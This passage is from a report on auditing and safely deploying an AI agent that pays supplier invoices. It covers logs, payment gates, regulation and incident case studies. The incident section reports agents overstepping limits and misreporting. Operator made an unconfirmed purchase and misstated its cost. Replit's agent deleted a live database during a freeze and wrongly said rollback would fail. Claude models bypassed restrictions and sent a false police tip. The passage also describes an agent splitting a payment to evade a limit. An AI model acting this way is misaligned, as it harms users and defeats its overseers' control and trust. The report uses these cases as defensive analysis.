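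In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues had three models answer questions about an agent's log, quote the passages they relied on and label who had written each one. The models could count a passage as corroborated only if it rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three overstated how much of their evidence met that test, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages didn't exist. The experiment concerned the evidence for an answer, not the reason for an action, but it suggests that a model's account of what its conclusions rest on is unreliable.

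Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that explanations can make an agent easier to audit, but can also lead people to trust it too much if the explanations don't reflect how it made its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their log because its form changes between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it.

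That may go too far for the invoice agent. If its reasoning includes the sentence "the supplier has confirmed its new account", an investigator would want to know, because the words may have come from a hidden line in the invoice. But the sentence proves only that the model wrote it, so the company still has to ask the supplier.

### Varying sequences and failed replays

A fixed program follows the same steps for every invoice, so an auditor can compare each run with the expected sequence. An agent may look up the order first on one invoice and the delivery record first on the next. If a search fails, it may retry or try something else. An unusual sequence could therefore indicate an attack or just another way of doing the job.

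The auditor therefore needs the failed steps as well as the successful ones. Suppose the agent proposes to pay an invoice for €5,600, the gate refuses under R2, and the agent then pays it in two parts of €2,800. Both payments comply with R1 to R4 and look ordinary on their own. The refusal just before them shows that the agent got around a limit. Nian and colleagues add that when a log contains no retry, a reader can't always tell whether none took place or one went unrecorded. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

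An investigator who runs a case again often cannot reproduce it exactly, because the model's output is partly random, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, and the purchasing system has changed since the original run. In the replay experiment described earlier, a new model reproduced none of the 99 logged cases from start to finish.

Repeated runs can still give much better evidence of what caused a payment than the agent's own explanation does. If the company has kept the original invoice and can still use the same model, it could run the case 20 times with the suspicious line and 20 times without it, in a copy of the system with no connection to the bank. If the agent pays the stranger in 12 of the runs with the line and in none of the runs without it, the line can clearly cause that payment and probably caused the original one.

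The gate is easier to replay because it is ordinary code. Anyone with the rule version, the payee list, the time and the day's earlier total can repeat its decision exactly. In the sample entry, €12,000 plus €4,200 is €16,200, which is below R3's limit, so the gate was right to allow the payment. The entry includes `payee_list` and `paid_today_before` so that an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct them from other records.

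### Record-keeping law

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, developers have to build high-risk AI systems so that they can log events by themselves for as long as they are in use. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organisation that uses the system follow its operation. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a July 2026 amendment did not change Article 12 or Article 19, which covers keeping logs.

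The amendment postponed these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

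Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Zhao points out that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 requires records without specifying which ones would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could comply and still be unable to show that its gate checked every payment.

Two older sets of rules are more specific about keeping records. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a contractual standard for organisations that handle card data, and Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission covers brokers and dealers in securities.

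| Rules | Who must comply | What they require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Keep automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| PCI DSS, version 4.0.1 | Organisations that store, process or transmit card data | Keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available |
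| SEC Rule 17a-4, as amended in 2022 | Brokers and dealers | Keep many records for three or six years, in a form that can't be rewritten or with a full, time-stamped trail of changes |

Under Article 26(6) of the AI Act, companies that use a high-risk system must also keep its logs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes. Banks and other financial institutions that provide such systems keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

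PCI DSS also requires each log entry to record the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether it succeeded, where it came from and what it affected. Those fields cover much of the sample entry but not the invoice, the rule version or the gate's reasons. The invoice agent pays by bank transfer, so the standard wouldn't apply unless the company also gave the agent card data. Tax and accounting law will usually require the company to keep the invoices themselves for several years, whatever software paid them.

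### Privacy and retention

An audit trail can contain personal data, such as the name, home address and bank account number on a self-employed carpenter's invoice. The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, but deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain.

Systems usually keep personal data outside the hash chain so that they can delete it without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* records each decision in the chain with a hash of the content and stores the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a new row to record the redaction. The chain can still be verified, and the log still shows that each decision was made and what the outcome was. *Mandato* also replaces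 sensitive values with hashes, so that the company can later reveal a value and prove that it hasn't changed.

A plain hash doesn't hide a value that others can guess. Someone could check whether the log contains a particular bank account number by hashing that number and searching the log for the result. The company can prevent this by appending a long random number to each value before hashing it, and deleting the random number when it deletes the original value.

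Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own encryption key, so that an auditor investigating three payments can read only those three. They derive these keys from one key for each batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. Destroying a single event's key isn't enough to erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again. They say that whether destroying keys counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

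Erasure also weakens the evidence. Once the company has deleted the carpenter's invoice and delivery note, it can still show that the agent paid €430 to an approved account and that the gate allowed the payment, but it can no longer check whether the invoice was genuine. A company that expects disputes over R5 therefore needs to keep those documents for as long as a supplier could bring a claim, and to record that reason before anyone asks it to delete them.

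## Incidents and surveys from deployed agents

Before launch, the invoice agent's audit trail covers little beyond the pilot. To learn what goes wrong in ordinary use, a reviewer has to look at agents that other people already run on real accounts, databases and websites. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 include enough detail to show which limit was missing. None involved an attacker, and an agent spent money in only one.

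### A grocery order without confirmation

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used websites through its own browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery delivery services so it could search. This also let it use the credit cards he had saved there.

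Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart. While Fowler was away from his computer, it bought a dozen there for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68. Fowler found out within minutes from an alert his credit card app sent to his phone.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. In the other 8%, the action could go ahead unless the user was watching. If each purchase carried that risk independently, a user who made nine purchases would have about a 53% chance of at least one going through without a confirmation request (1 − 0.92⁹ ≈ 0.53). At the same rate, an invoice agent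 that should request 1,000 confirmations a day would skip 80 of them.

A skipped confirmation does no harm if the user wanted the purchase anyway, so OpenAI also measured mistakes. Before adding safeguards, it ran 100 typical prompts and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%. If the same reduction applied to those five errors, about one task in 200 would still end in a serious error. The egg purchase in Fowler's case is roughly the kind of failure to expect from these figures.

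Operator also had a stricter control that didn't depend on the model. On certain sensitive sites, the software paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This control apparently didn't apply to Instacart, since the order went through while Fowler was away.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that stricter confirmation requirements were in progress. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model but kept the same layered approach to safety (OpenAI, 2025). The new version's system card still describes a model that should ask before it submits a purchase. Newer models may well ask more reliably, but a search for prices doesn't need a credit card, and without one Operator could not have bought the eggs, however badly it misread the request.

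### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. By SaaStr's account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

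The agent needed permission to change a database because developers constantly alter test data. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of his app shared a database, so the agent's permission to change test data also let it destroy live data. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's platform offered no way to enforce it.

Lemkin seems to have learned of the deletion from the agent, since he told Fortune (2025) that "it told me it deleted the database". The agent also wrongly reported that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent attributed the deletion to panic after database queries came back empty. Nobody can check that explanation, and it is no better as evidence than the stated reasons discussed earlier. The false statement about the rollback matters more in practice,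 because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. Likewise, if the invoice agent reports that a payment can't be recalled, the company should check with the bank.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", which is how a safety property is phrased. Within days the company announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to the development database by default. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was in beta testing and due to reach all users within weeks, and Replit's documentation now describes the two databases as running on different infrastructure. Replit also improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

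The separation comes closest to Masad's standard, because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

### A false tip to the police

The most recent of the three cases happened in testing, though on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the actions into four categories. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

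Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. The message claimed that the writer recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

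In this incident, the model's instructions were incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal details, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but a program that checked the run against the more specific prohibitions would have found no violation.

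The police didn't notice the tip either until Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police complained of a two-month delay, but 81 days had passed since the tip was submitted.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training, because most of the actions followed one pattern, in which a restriction kept a model from completing a task and the model worked around it instead of stopping. This pattern is a particular concern for anyone who runs an agent behind a gate, because a refused payment is that kind of restriction.

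A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four more serious cases, in which models reached real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. A company can make the same mistake in a pilot if the test copy of its invoice agent still has a working connection to the bank. Before the pilot starts, somebody should send a payment request from the test system and confirm that it doesn't reach the bank.

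### The same weaknesses in an invoice agent

| Weakness | Where it appeared | What it would look like in the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that exists only as an instruction | Operator's confirmations, Replit's freeze | A message says "stop all payments", but the agent's access to the bank still works |
| Access wider than the task | Saved credit cards, the live database | The login for reading the payee list can also edit it |
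| A list of forbidden actions with a gap | The false tip | The agent may not pay suspended suppliers, but nothing excludes unknown ones |
| Late detection | The false tip | An auditor finds a false delivery record months after the payment |
| A test connected to live systems | Anthropic's security tests | A pilot invoice triggers a real transfer |

In the Operator and Replit cases, people treated an instruction as an enforced limit. An instruction makes an action less likely, and repeating it may help, but Lemkin's freeze was still not enforced after eleven repetitions. A gate configured with the right rule would have blocked the egg purchase or the deletion without having to interpret what anyone wanted.

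The false tip shows why that proviso matters. Anthropic's instructions listed what the model must not do, so anything missing from the list was allowed. R1 instead lists the accounts the agent may pay and excludes all others, including ones nobody has thought of. Companies can't always write rules this way. An agent that has to explore unfamiliar websites can't work from a complete list of permitted pages, which is one reason paying invoices is easier to secure than browsing.

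Slow detection increases the loss because payments can be repeated. Fowler's card alert would have let him stop a second purchase. If a dishonest supplier collected R3's €20,000 maximum every working day for as long as the false tip went unreported, the company would lose more than €1.1 million.

All three cases are useful because someone worked out which limit was missing. They don't show how common these weaknesses are, because cases that nobody could explain are less likely to be written up in this detail.

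### What surveys count

Surveys cover far more companies than incident reports do. They are a reasonable source on what companies use and worry about, but a much weaker one on how often agents do harm.

Adoption figures, such as the 67% of finance teams cited earlier, depend on what respondents count as AI. *Measuring Agents in Production* is more specific because it asked about agents in real use. But its detailed interviews were with 20 teams that had deployed agents, so they would miss a company that abandoned its agent after a bad pilot or withdrew it after a loss. NIST's request for information has a similar limitation because it includes only people who chose to respond. They widely agreed that security concerns hold back adoption, and they may be right, but people without such concerns had less reason to write in.

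Surveys of breaches have further problems, particularly when the sponsor sells security products. Suppose such a sponsor asks 500 security managers, "Has your organisation had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year?", and 60% say yes. Those managers might be counting events as different as a theft, a malicious invoice that the gate blocked, and an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. Only the theft would be a violation in the sense used for the invoice agent, because no agent executed a forbidden action in the other two cases.

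People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. If 20% of companies had an incident and their managers were three times as likely to respond as managers elsewhere, 43% of the answers would be yes (0.2 × 3 ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8)). A larger sample wouldn't correct this bias. It can arise without any dishonesty by the vendor, though the vendor has little reason to look for a less alarming figure.

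Even with perfect answers, the survey would count companies instead of transactions. Two companies could have agents that break a rule at random, on average once in every 100,000 payments, while one company makes 1,000 payments a day and the other makes ten.

| Company | Payments in a year | Chance of at least one violation in the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 365,000 | 97% |
| Small | 3,650 | 4% |

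Although the agents are equally reliable, the large company will almost certainly answer yes and the small one probably no. The same agents would therefore look dangerous in a survey of large companies and safe in a survey of small ones. Differences in monitoring also distort the answers. A company that compares its log with the bank's ledger every night will find more violations than one that checks a sample each week, so the more careful company looks worse.

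A financial regulator or central bank is better placed to survey firms about their agents because it can define its terms and require an answer from every firm it supervises, including those with nothing to report. It would be most useful to ask for each agent's level of autonomy, from advice only (Level 0) to full autonomy (Level 3). To calculate an incident rate, the regulator would also need the number of payments and violations, and some account of how each firm looks for violations.

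### Incidents without a denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for one. For deployed agents, public records cover some of the incidents but contain almost no data on the opportunities. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, bases its entry about the Operator purchase on a single report, Fowler's column. The entry doesn't indicate how many purchases Operator had made by then. One unwanted order in 1,000 purchases would be a serious warning, but if Operator had made ten million purchases with no other failures, it would have been remarkably reliable.

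These incidents became public through people and companies that could publicise them. The person who received unordered groceries writes for a national newspaper, Lemkin had an audience, and Anthropic publishes reports on its models' behaviour. Other people may have received groceries they hadn't ordered without the incident becoming public. A finance department that loses €4,900 has reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and the risk of inviting more fraud.

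The law fills only part of this gap. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like one involving its agents and a hijacked German wiki. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models considered to pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. This rule doesn't require a company that only uses such a model to report, for example, that its invoice agent paid the wrong supplier.

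Incident databases can also get the facts wrong. A partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), reports permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The monitor dates the incident to 19 July, only a day after his first public posts about it, so the entry may reflect early news coverage. Anyone adding up losses from such entries would overstate this one.

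Incident databases miss failures that nobody notices. A supplier whose invoice goes unpaid will complain, but one who receives €480 instead of €430 may not. Complaints therefore reveal task failures much more readily than overpayments, and a company that receives few complaints could still be losing money steadily.

Anthropic's search for incidents in its security tests shows that an incident rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator, even when a company holds all the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate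 about 2,500 times lower than the first. Most of the additional transcripts probably came from runs in which the model could not have reached an outside system, so they provide little evidence of how it behaves when it can.

The company that owns the invoice agent can calculate a more meaningful incident rate for its own agent, because the bank's ledger shows how many payments were made. Other people's incidents are more useful as a source of tests. For example, the company could ask a test copy of the agent to compare two suppliers' prices and see whether it places an order. It could also withdraw the copy's access halfway through a batch and see whether any more payments go out.

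## Combining the evidence in a release decision

When the company decides whether to release the invoice agent, it has pilot results, attack tests, the gate's code, a log and perhaps some signed mandates. It can combine these in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions supporting it. It can't average them into a score, because a good pilot doesn't make up for a second route to the bank.

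Engineers have long used such arguments for dangerous installations. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a "safety case" from offshore operators. Besides following a list of rules, operators now had to argue that they had found and controlled the main hazards on their own platform.

To build an assurance case, a team starts with one claim, splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each, and writes down its assumptions. The team also looks for defeaters, facts that would make a claim false even if all the evidence were correct. For example, the payment gate may have refused all 200 test payments to strangers, but an agent that can also use a company card can still pay a stranger with the card.

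### A case for the invoice agent

Suppose the company starts with 40 of its 300 suppliers. Its top claim is that no executed payment breaks R1 to R4, and that losses from breaches of R5 stay below €100,000 per incident. An incident runs from the first wrong payment until payments stop.

| Rule | Supporting evidence | Assumptions | Defeaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, approved payees | Review of the gate's code; test payments to unlisted accounts; nightly comparison with the bank's ledger | The payee list is correct, and the bank accepts requests only from the gate | A clerk enters a fraudster's account; the agent finds another way to pay |
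| R2, €5,000 per payment | Test payments just below, at and just above the limit, in every currency | Amounts and exchange rates are correct | One program counts in euros and another in cents |
| R3, €20,000 per payee and day | Simultaneous test requests for one payee | One total covers every gate and all of a payee's accounts | A supplier has two accounts on the list, each with its own total |
| R4, no payment after revocation | Drills in which someone revokes access during a batch | The gate reads the current status before each payment | The gate relies on a saved copy of the status |
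| R5, genuine invoices for goods received | Pilot results; attack tests; checks against orders and deliveries; independent counts of goods; a total daily cap | Someone finds a false delivery within two days, and payments then stop | The person who counts the goods is working with the supplier |

Writing the table reveals a fault in the R3 code shown earlier. The code keeps a total for each account, so a supplier with two approved accounts could receive €40,000 a day. The company has to either keep a total for each supplier or allow each supplier only one account.

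Pilot results and attack tests appear as evidence only under R5. The argument for the other rules depends on the gate, and if an agent could bypass the gate, no number of compliant payments would make up for that flaw. Trials can still refute the argument, since a single payment to an unlisted account would show that something in the R1 row is wrong.

The word "never" in R1 to R4 is true only while the assumptions hold. If the case has eight independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of holding all year, the chance that at least one will fail is about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). Each assumption therefore needs a named person who checks it regularly. The payee list deserves the most attention because people change it most often.

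*Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, is a useful source of defeaters because it describes payments that go wrong even though every earlier check passed. The company may have approved one agent while another carries out the payment, or software may reuse an account after the company has withdrawn it. In these cases the login is valid and the mandate exists, but nobody has checked whether this exact instruction may settle now. The draft also notes that payment message standards don't stop a second valid message that differs in one important field. A tester can check for this by getting a payment approved, changing the account number and sending it again.

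### Why R5 needs a loss limit

The company can limit how much money a breach of R5 costs, but it can't claim that the agent will never break R5, because the gate can't check whether the goods arrived, and neither the pilot nor the attack tests can rule out a breach.

R3 is a weak limit for this purpose. With 40 approved payees, it allows 40 × €20,000 = €800,000 a day. Suppose the company adds a total cap of €50,000 a day and finds any fraud within two days:

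maximum loss = daily cap × days until payments stop = €50,000 × 2 = €100,000

The gate can enforce the total cap the same way as R3. This cap should also apply to any 24-hour period rather than reset at midnight, because a 48-hour fraud could otherwise span three calendar days and cost €150,000.

The two days are harder to guarantee. If the company relied on its weekly sample, a fraud could run for seven days and cost €350,000, or more if the sample missed it. A false delivery wouldn't show up in the bank's ledger either, so someone other than the person who recorded the delivery has to count the goods.

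Suppose such a count has a 30% chance of exposing each false delivery by the next day. If a thief sends ten false invoices for €4,900 in one day, the chance that all ten go undetected is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). A thief who sends one €490 invoice a month would last longer, but would get about €1,600 on average before somebody noticed. Both figures assume that the checks are independent, and an accomplice in the warehouse would make them all fail. The €100,000 is therefore a firm limit on what can leave in two days, but the limit on the total loss depends on how reliable the count is.

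The cap also applies to legitimate payments. These use up part of it, which leaves less for a thief to take, but a fault could exhaust it by mid-morning and leave suppliers unpaid. When the agent reaches 1,000 payments a day, the €50,000 cap would allow an average of only €50 per payment. The company would have to raise the cap, and its possible loss would rise in proportion.

### Releasing the agent in stages

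The company can increase the agent's authority gradually and decide in advance what evidence each step requires. For these decisions, Qi and colleagues recommend measuring both an agent's results and how it works, for example by tracking its rule violations and the completeness of its records. The thresholds here are examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company needs before the next stage |
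| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Recommendations only | Propose payments, which clerks make themselves | 600 invoices from all 40 suppliers, with no proposal that breaks a rule |
| 2. Approval of every payment | Request payments, which go out if the gate and a clerk both approve | A gate that passes its tests, a successful stop drill, and a known error rate for the clerks |
| 3. Autonomy under a low cap | Pay the 40 suppliers alone, up to €50,000 a day | 3,000 payments without a violation, and planted false deliveries found within two days |
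| 4. Higher caps | Pay more suppliers and larger totals, one increase at a time | A new loss limit that the finance director accepts before each increase |

In stage 1, clerks should record their own decision before they see the agent's proposal, so that the two are independent. In stage 3, 3,000 payments without a violation bring the upper bound on the violation rate down to 0.1%. Reaching that number takes 75 working days at 40 payments a day, and a 0.1% rate would still mean an average of one violation every 25 working days. The company can plant false deliveries safely by setting up a test supplier whose bank account it owns.

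If the agent misses a criterion, the company should keep it at that stage or move it back. The company should set each threshold before it has the results, because people are tempted to relax a threshold after a near miss. It should also repeat the attack tests before each increase in the cap, since thieves have more to gain when the cap is higher.

#### A stop mechanism

Settled payments often can't be reversed, so Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, see a strong case for "kill switches" that interrupt an agent before more money leaves. Algorithmic trading has long used kill switches, but a badly designed one can become a single point of failure or let an attacker shut down payments. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend responding in several steps instead of one abrupt shutdown, establishing clearly who may trigger each response,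 and keeping the effect local.

For the invoice agent, the mildest response could be to suspend payments to one supplier, the next to send every payment to a clerk, and the strongest to refuse all payments. The gate should enforce all three, because a message asking the agent to stop may fail, as the code freeze at Replit did. Any trained clerk should be able to stop payments, but restarting them should require two people.

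A drill can show whether the stop mechanism works. A tester queues 50 requests, triggers the stop after the tenth, and checks with the bank that the gate sent nothing afterwards. At least one drill should take place on a Friday evening, when the person who knows the system best has gone home.

### Human approval and its errors

Clerks approve every payment in stage 2, but they make mistakes too. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-risk or high-value transactions, but say it isn't enough on its own, particularly when time is short or many failures happen at once. Slow approvals can also leave a payment network short of money at the wrong moment. For the invoice agent, a slow clerk mostly causes late payments.

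Experiments in other fields suggest that people miss errors more often when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Bad invoices are probably rarer than one in a hundred.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid. These participants missed events when the aid did not flag them. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted the aid. Participants without the aid monitored better.

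Approval fatigue has a close parallel in medicine. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings from prescribing software. Many of those overrides were sensible because the warnings were unimportant. But a clerk who has approved 999 good payments in a row may approve a bad one out of habit.

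None of these studies involved invoices, so the company has to measure its own clerks by planting false invoices among the real ones. If the clerks catch all 50 false invoices, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is still about 6%. If the clerks miss 30% and the agent proposes one bad payment in 1,000, a bad payment would go out about every three days at full volume. A second reviewer would cut the miss rate from 30% to 9% only if the two worked independently, which is unlikely if the second can see that the first approved the payment.

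Clerks can't review every payment carefully at full volume, so the company might send them only invoices above €2,000. A fraudster who learned of the threshold would charge €1,900, so clerks should also see a random selection of smaller invoices. They should check the original invoice, the order and the delivery record, because a hidden instruction could have shaped the agent's summary.

### Changes that require a new approval

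An assurance case describes one version of the system. The company should list in advance the changes that reopen it:

- **A new model, or an update under the same name.** The gate's tests remain valid, but the company has to repeat the trials and attack tests.
- **New instructions, tools, data sources or memory.** The company repeats the affected tests and checks again that the agent has no other way to pay.
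- **A change to the gate or its rules.** The company tests the gate and replays old cases through it.
- **A higher cap or more suppliers.** The company recalculates the possible loss.
- **A change in who maintains the payee list, counts goods or watches alerts.** The software is the same, but an assumption may no longer hold.
- **A violation or a failed drill.** The company corrects the argument before payments resume.

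The company can answer some of these questions from old logs, without new runs. Suppose it wants to lower R2 from €5,000 to €3,000. An old payment of €2,000 would pass under both limits, so its record still applies. The new limit would block an old payment of €4,000. If every refused invoice goes to a clerk, the company knows what happens next and can count the case. But if the agent is allowed to try again, the log doesn't show whether it would split the payment in two.

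A log of 7,200 runs did not contain enough information for Zhao and colleagues to decide on either of two gates that let an agent retry, so they needed the reruns described earlier.

Raising R2 is also harder to assess than lowering it, because the log contains no outcomes for payments that the old gate refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise companies to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is still safe, then replay those logs through stricter gates.

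The log should also record when each violation happened. If a new gate would have stopped a run halfway, but the log shows only that the run contained a violation, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. In the researchers' experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest rate of harm they had to allow for by as much as 2.5 times.

An unannounced model update would make the old logs misleading, so the company should ask its provider for a fixed version and advance warning of updates. If it can't get either, it should pause autonomous payments.

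### What regulators, certifiers and insurers ask for

Most bodies that have addressed agents in finance supervise banks or publish voluntary standards. Their requirements will therefore usually reach the invoice agent's owner indirectly, through its bank, insurer or a large customer.

#### United States

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risk of faulty or misused models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from one of these regulators, excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes rule-based software that involves no statistical or economic theory, so it would cover neither an agent's language model nor its gate. The guidance isn't enforceable. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

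Banks still have to manage the risk. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote that leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's own governance. An opinion piece in American Banker also argues that governance applies to agents, and that the regulators left them out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework.

US regulators have also asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape,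 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal approach.

#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover AI agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: institutions should make clear who is accountable, manage risks throughout a system's life, cover AI they buy from others, and match their effort to the risk.

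The parts of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines on AI risk management that cover oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls in October 2028. According to Fintech News Singapore, the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft included testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

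A design that MAS published with a group of firms in July is much closer to the invoice agent's set-up. Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) puts a check between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Fintech News Singapore reports that the check can approve the action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed with a flag. A tamper-evident log records the action, the rules and the result. Firms have tried the design in areas including payments and treasury work, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). However, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

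For now, MAS is cautious about consumers' agents. Its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned people in November not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol for checking an agent's identity and authority.

#### Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its approach to model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. These banks need to keep an inventory of their models and have them validated by people independent of the developers. The statement's definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover language models. The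 PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based software that materially affects business decisions. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England has more recently been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of rapid advances in AI.

#### Standards, certificates and insurance

The separation-of-duties control quoted earlier comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which also covers least privilege and audit logs. In August 2025, NIST began work on versions of the catalogue for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. Private companies can use the catalogue voluntarily.

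AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines certification with insurance. It requires third-party attack tests, limits on unsafe tool calls and logs of the agent's activity. A certificate can show that an auditor looked at all three, but the buyer still has to check whether the certified set-up had the same tools and permissions as its own.

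Zhao and colleagues point out that insurers, certifiers and courts need a stated loss, evidence for it and a measure of uncertainty. An insurer decides whether to cover an AI system, and at what price, based on a technical examination. An assurance case with a €100,000 loss limit gives the insurer a figure to examine. The company should also read its existing crime policy, because cover for payment fraud often refers to a deceived employee, and an insurer might argue that an AI agent isn't an employee.

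| Source | Status for agents | Test results | Enforced limits | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal model-risk guidance | Excludes them; not enforceable | No | No | No |
| Singapore's guidelines | Apply from 2027 and 2028 | Yes | Controls in proportion to risk | Inventory of AI in use |
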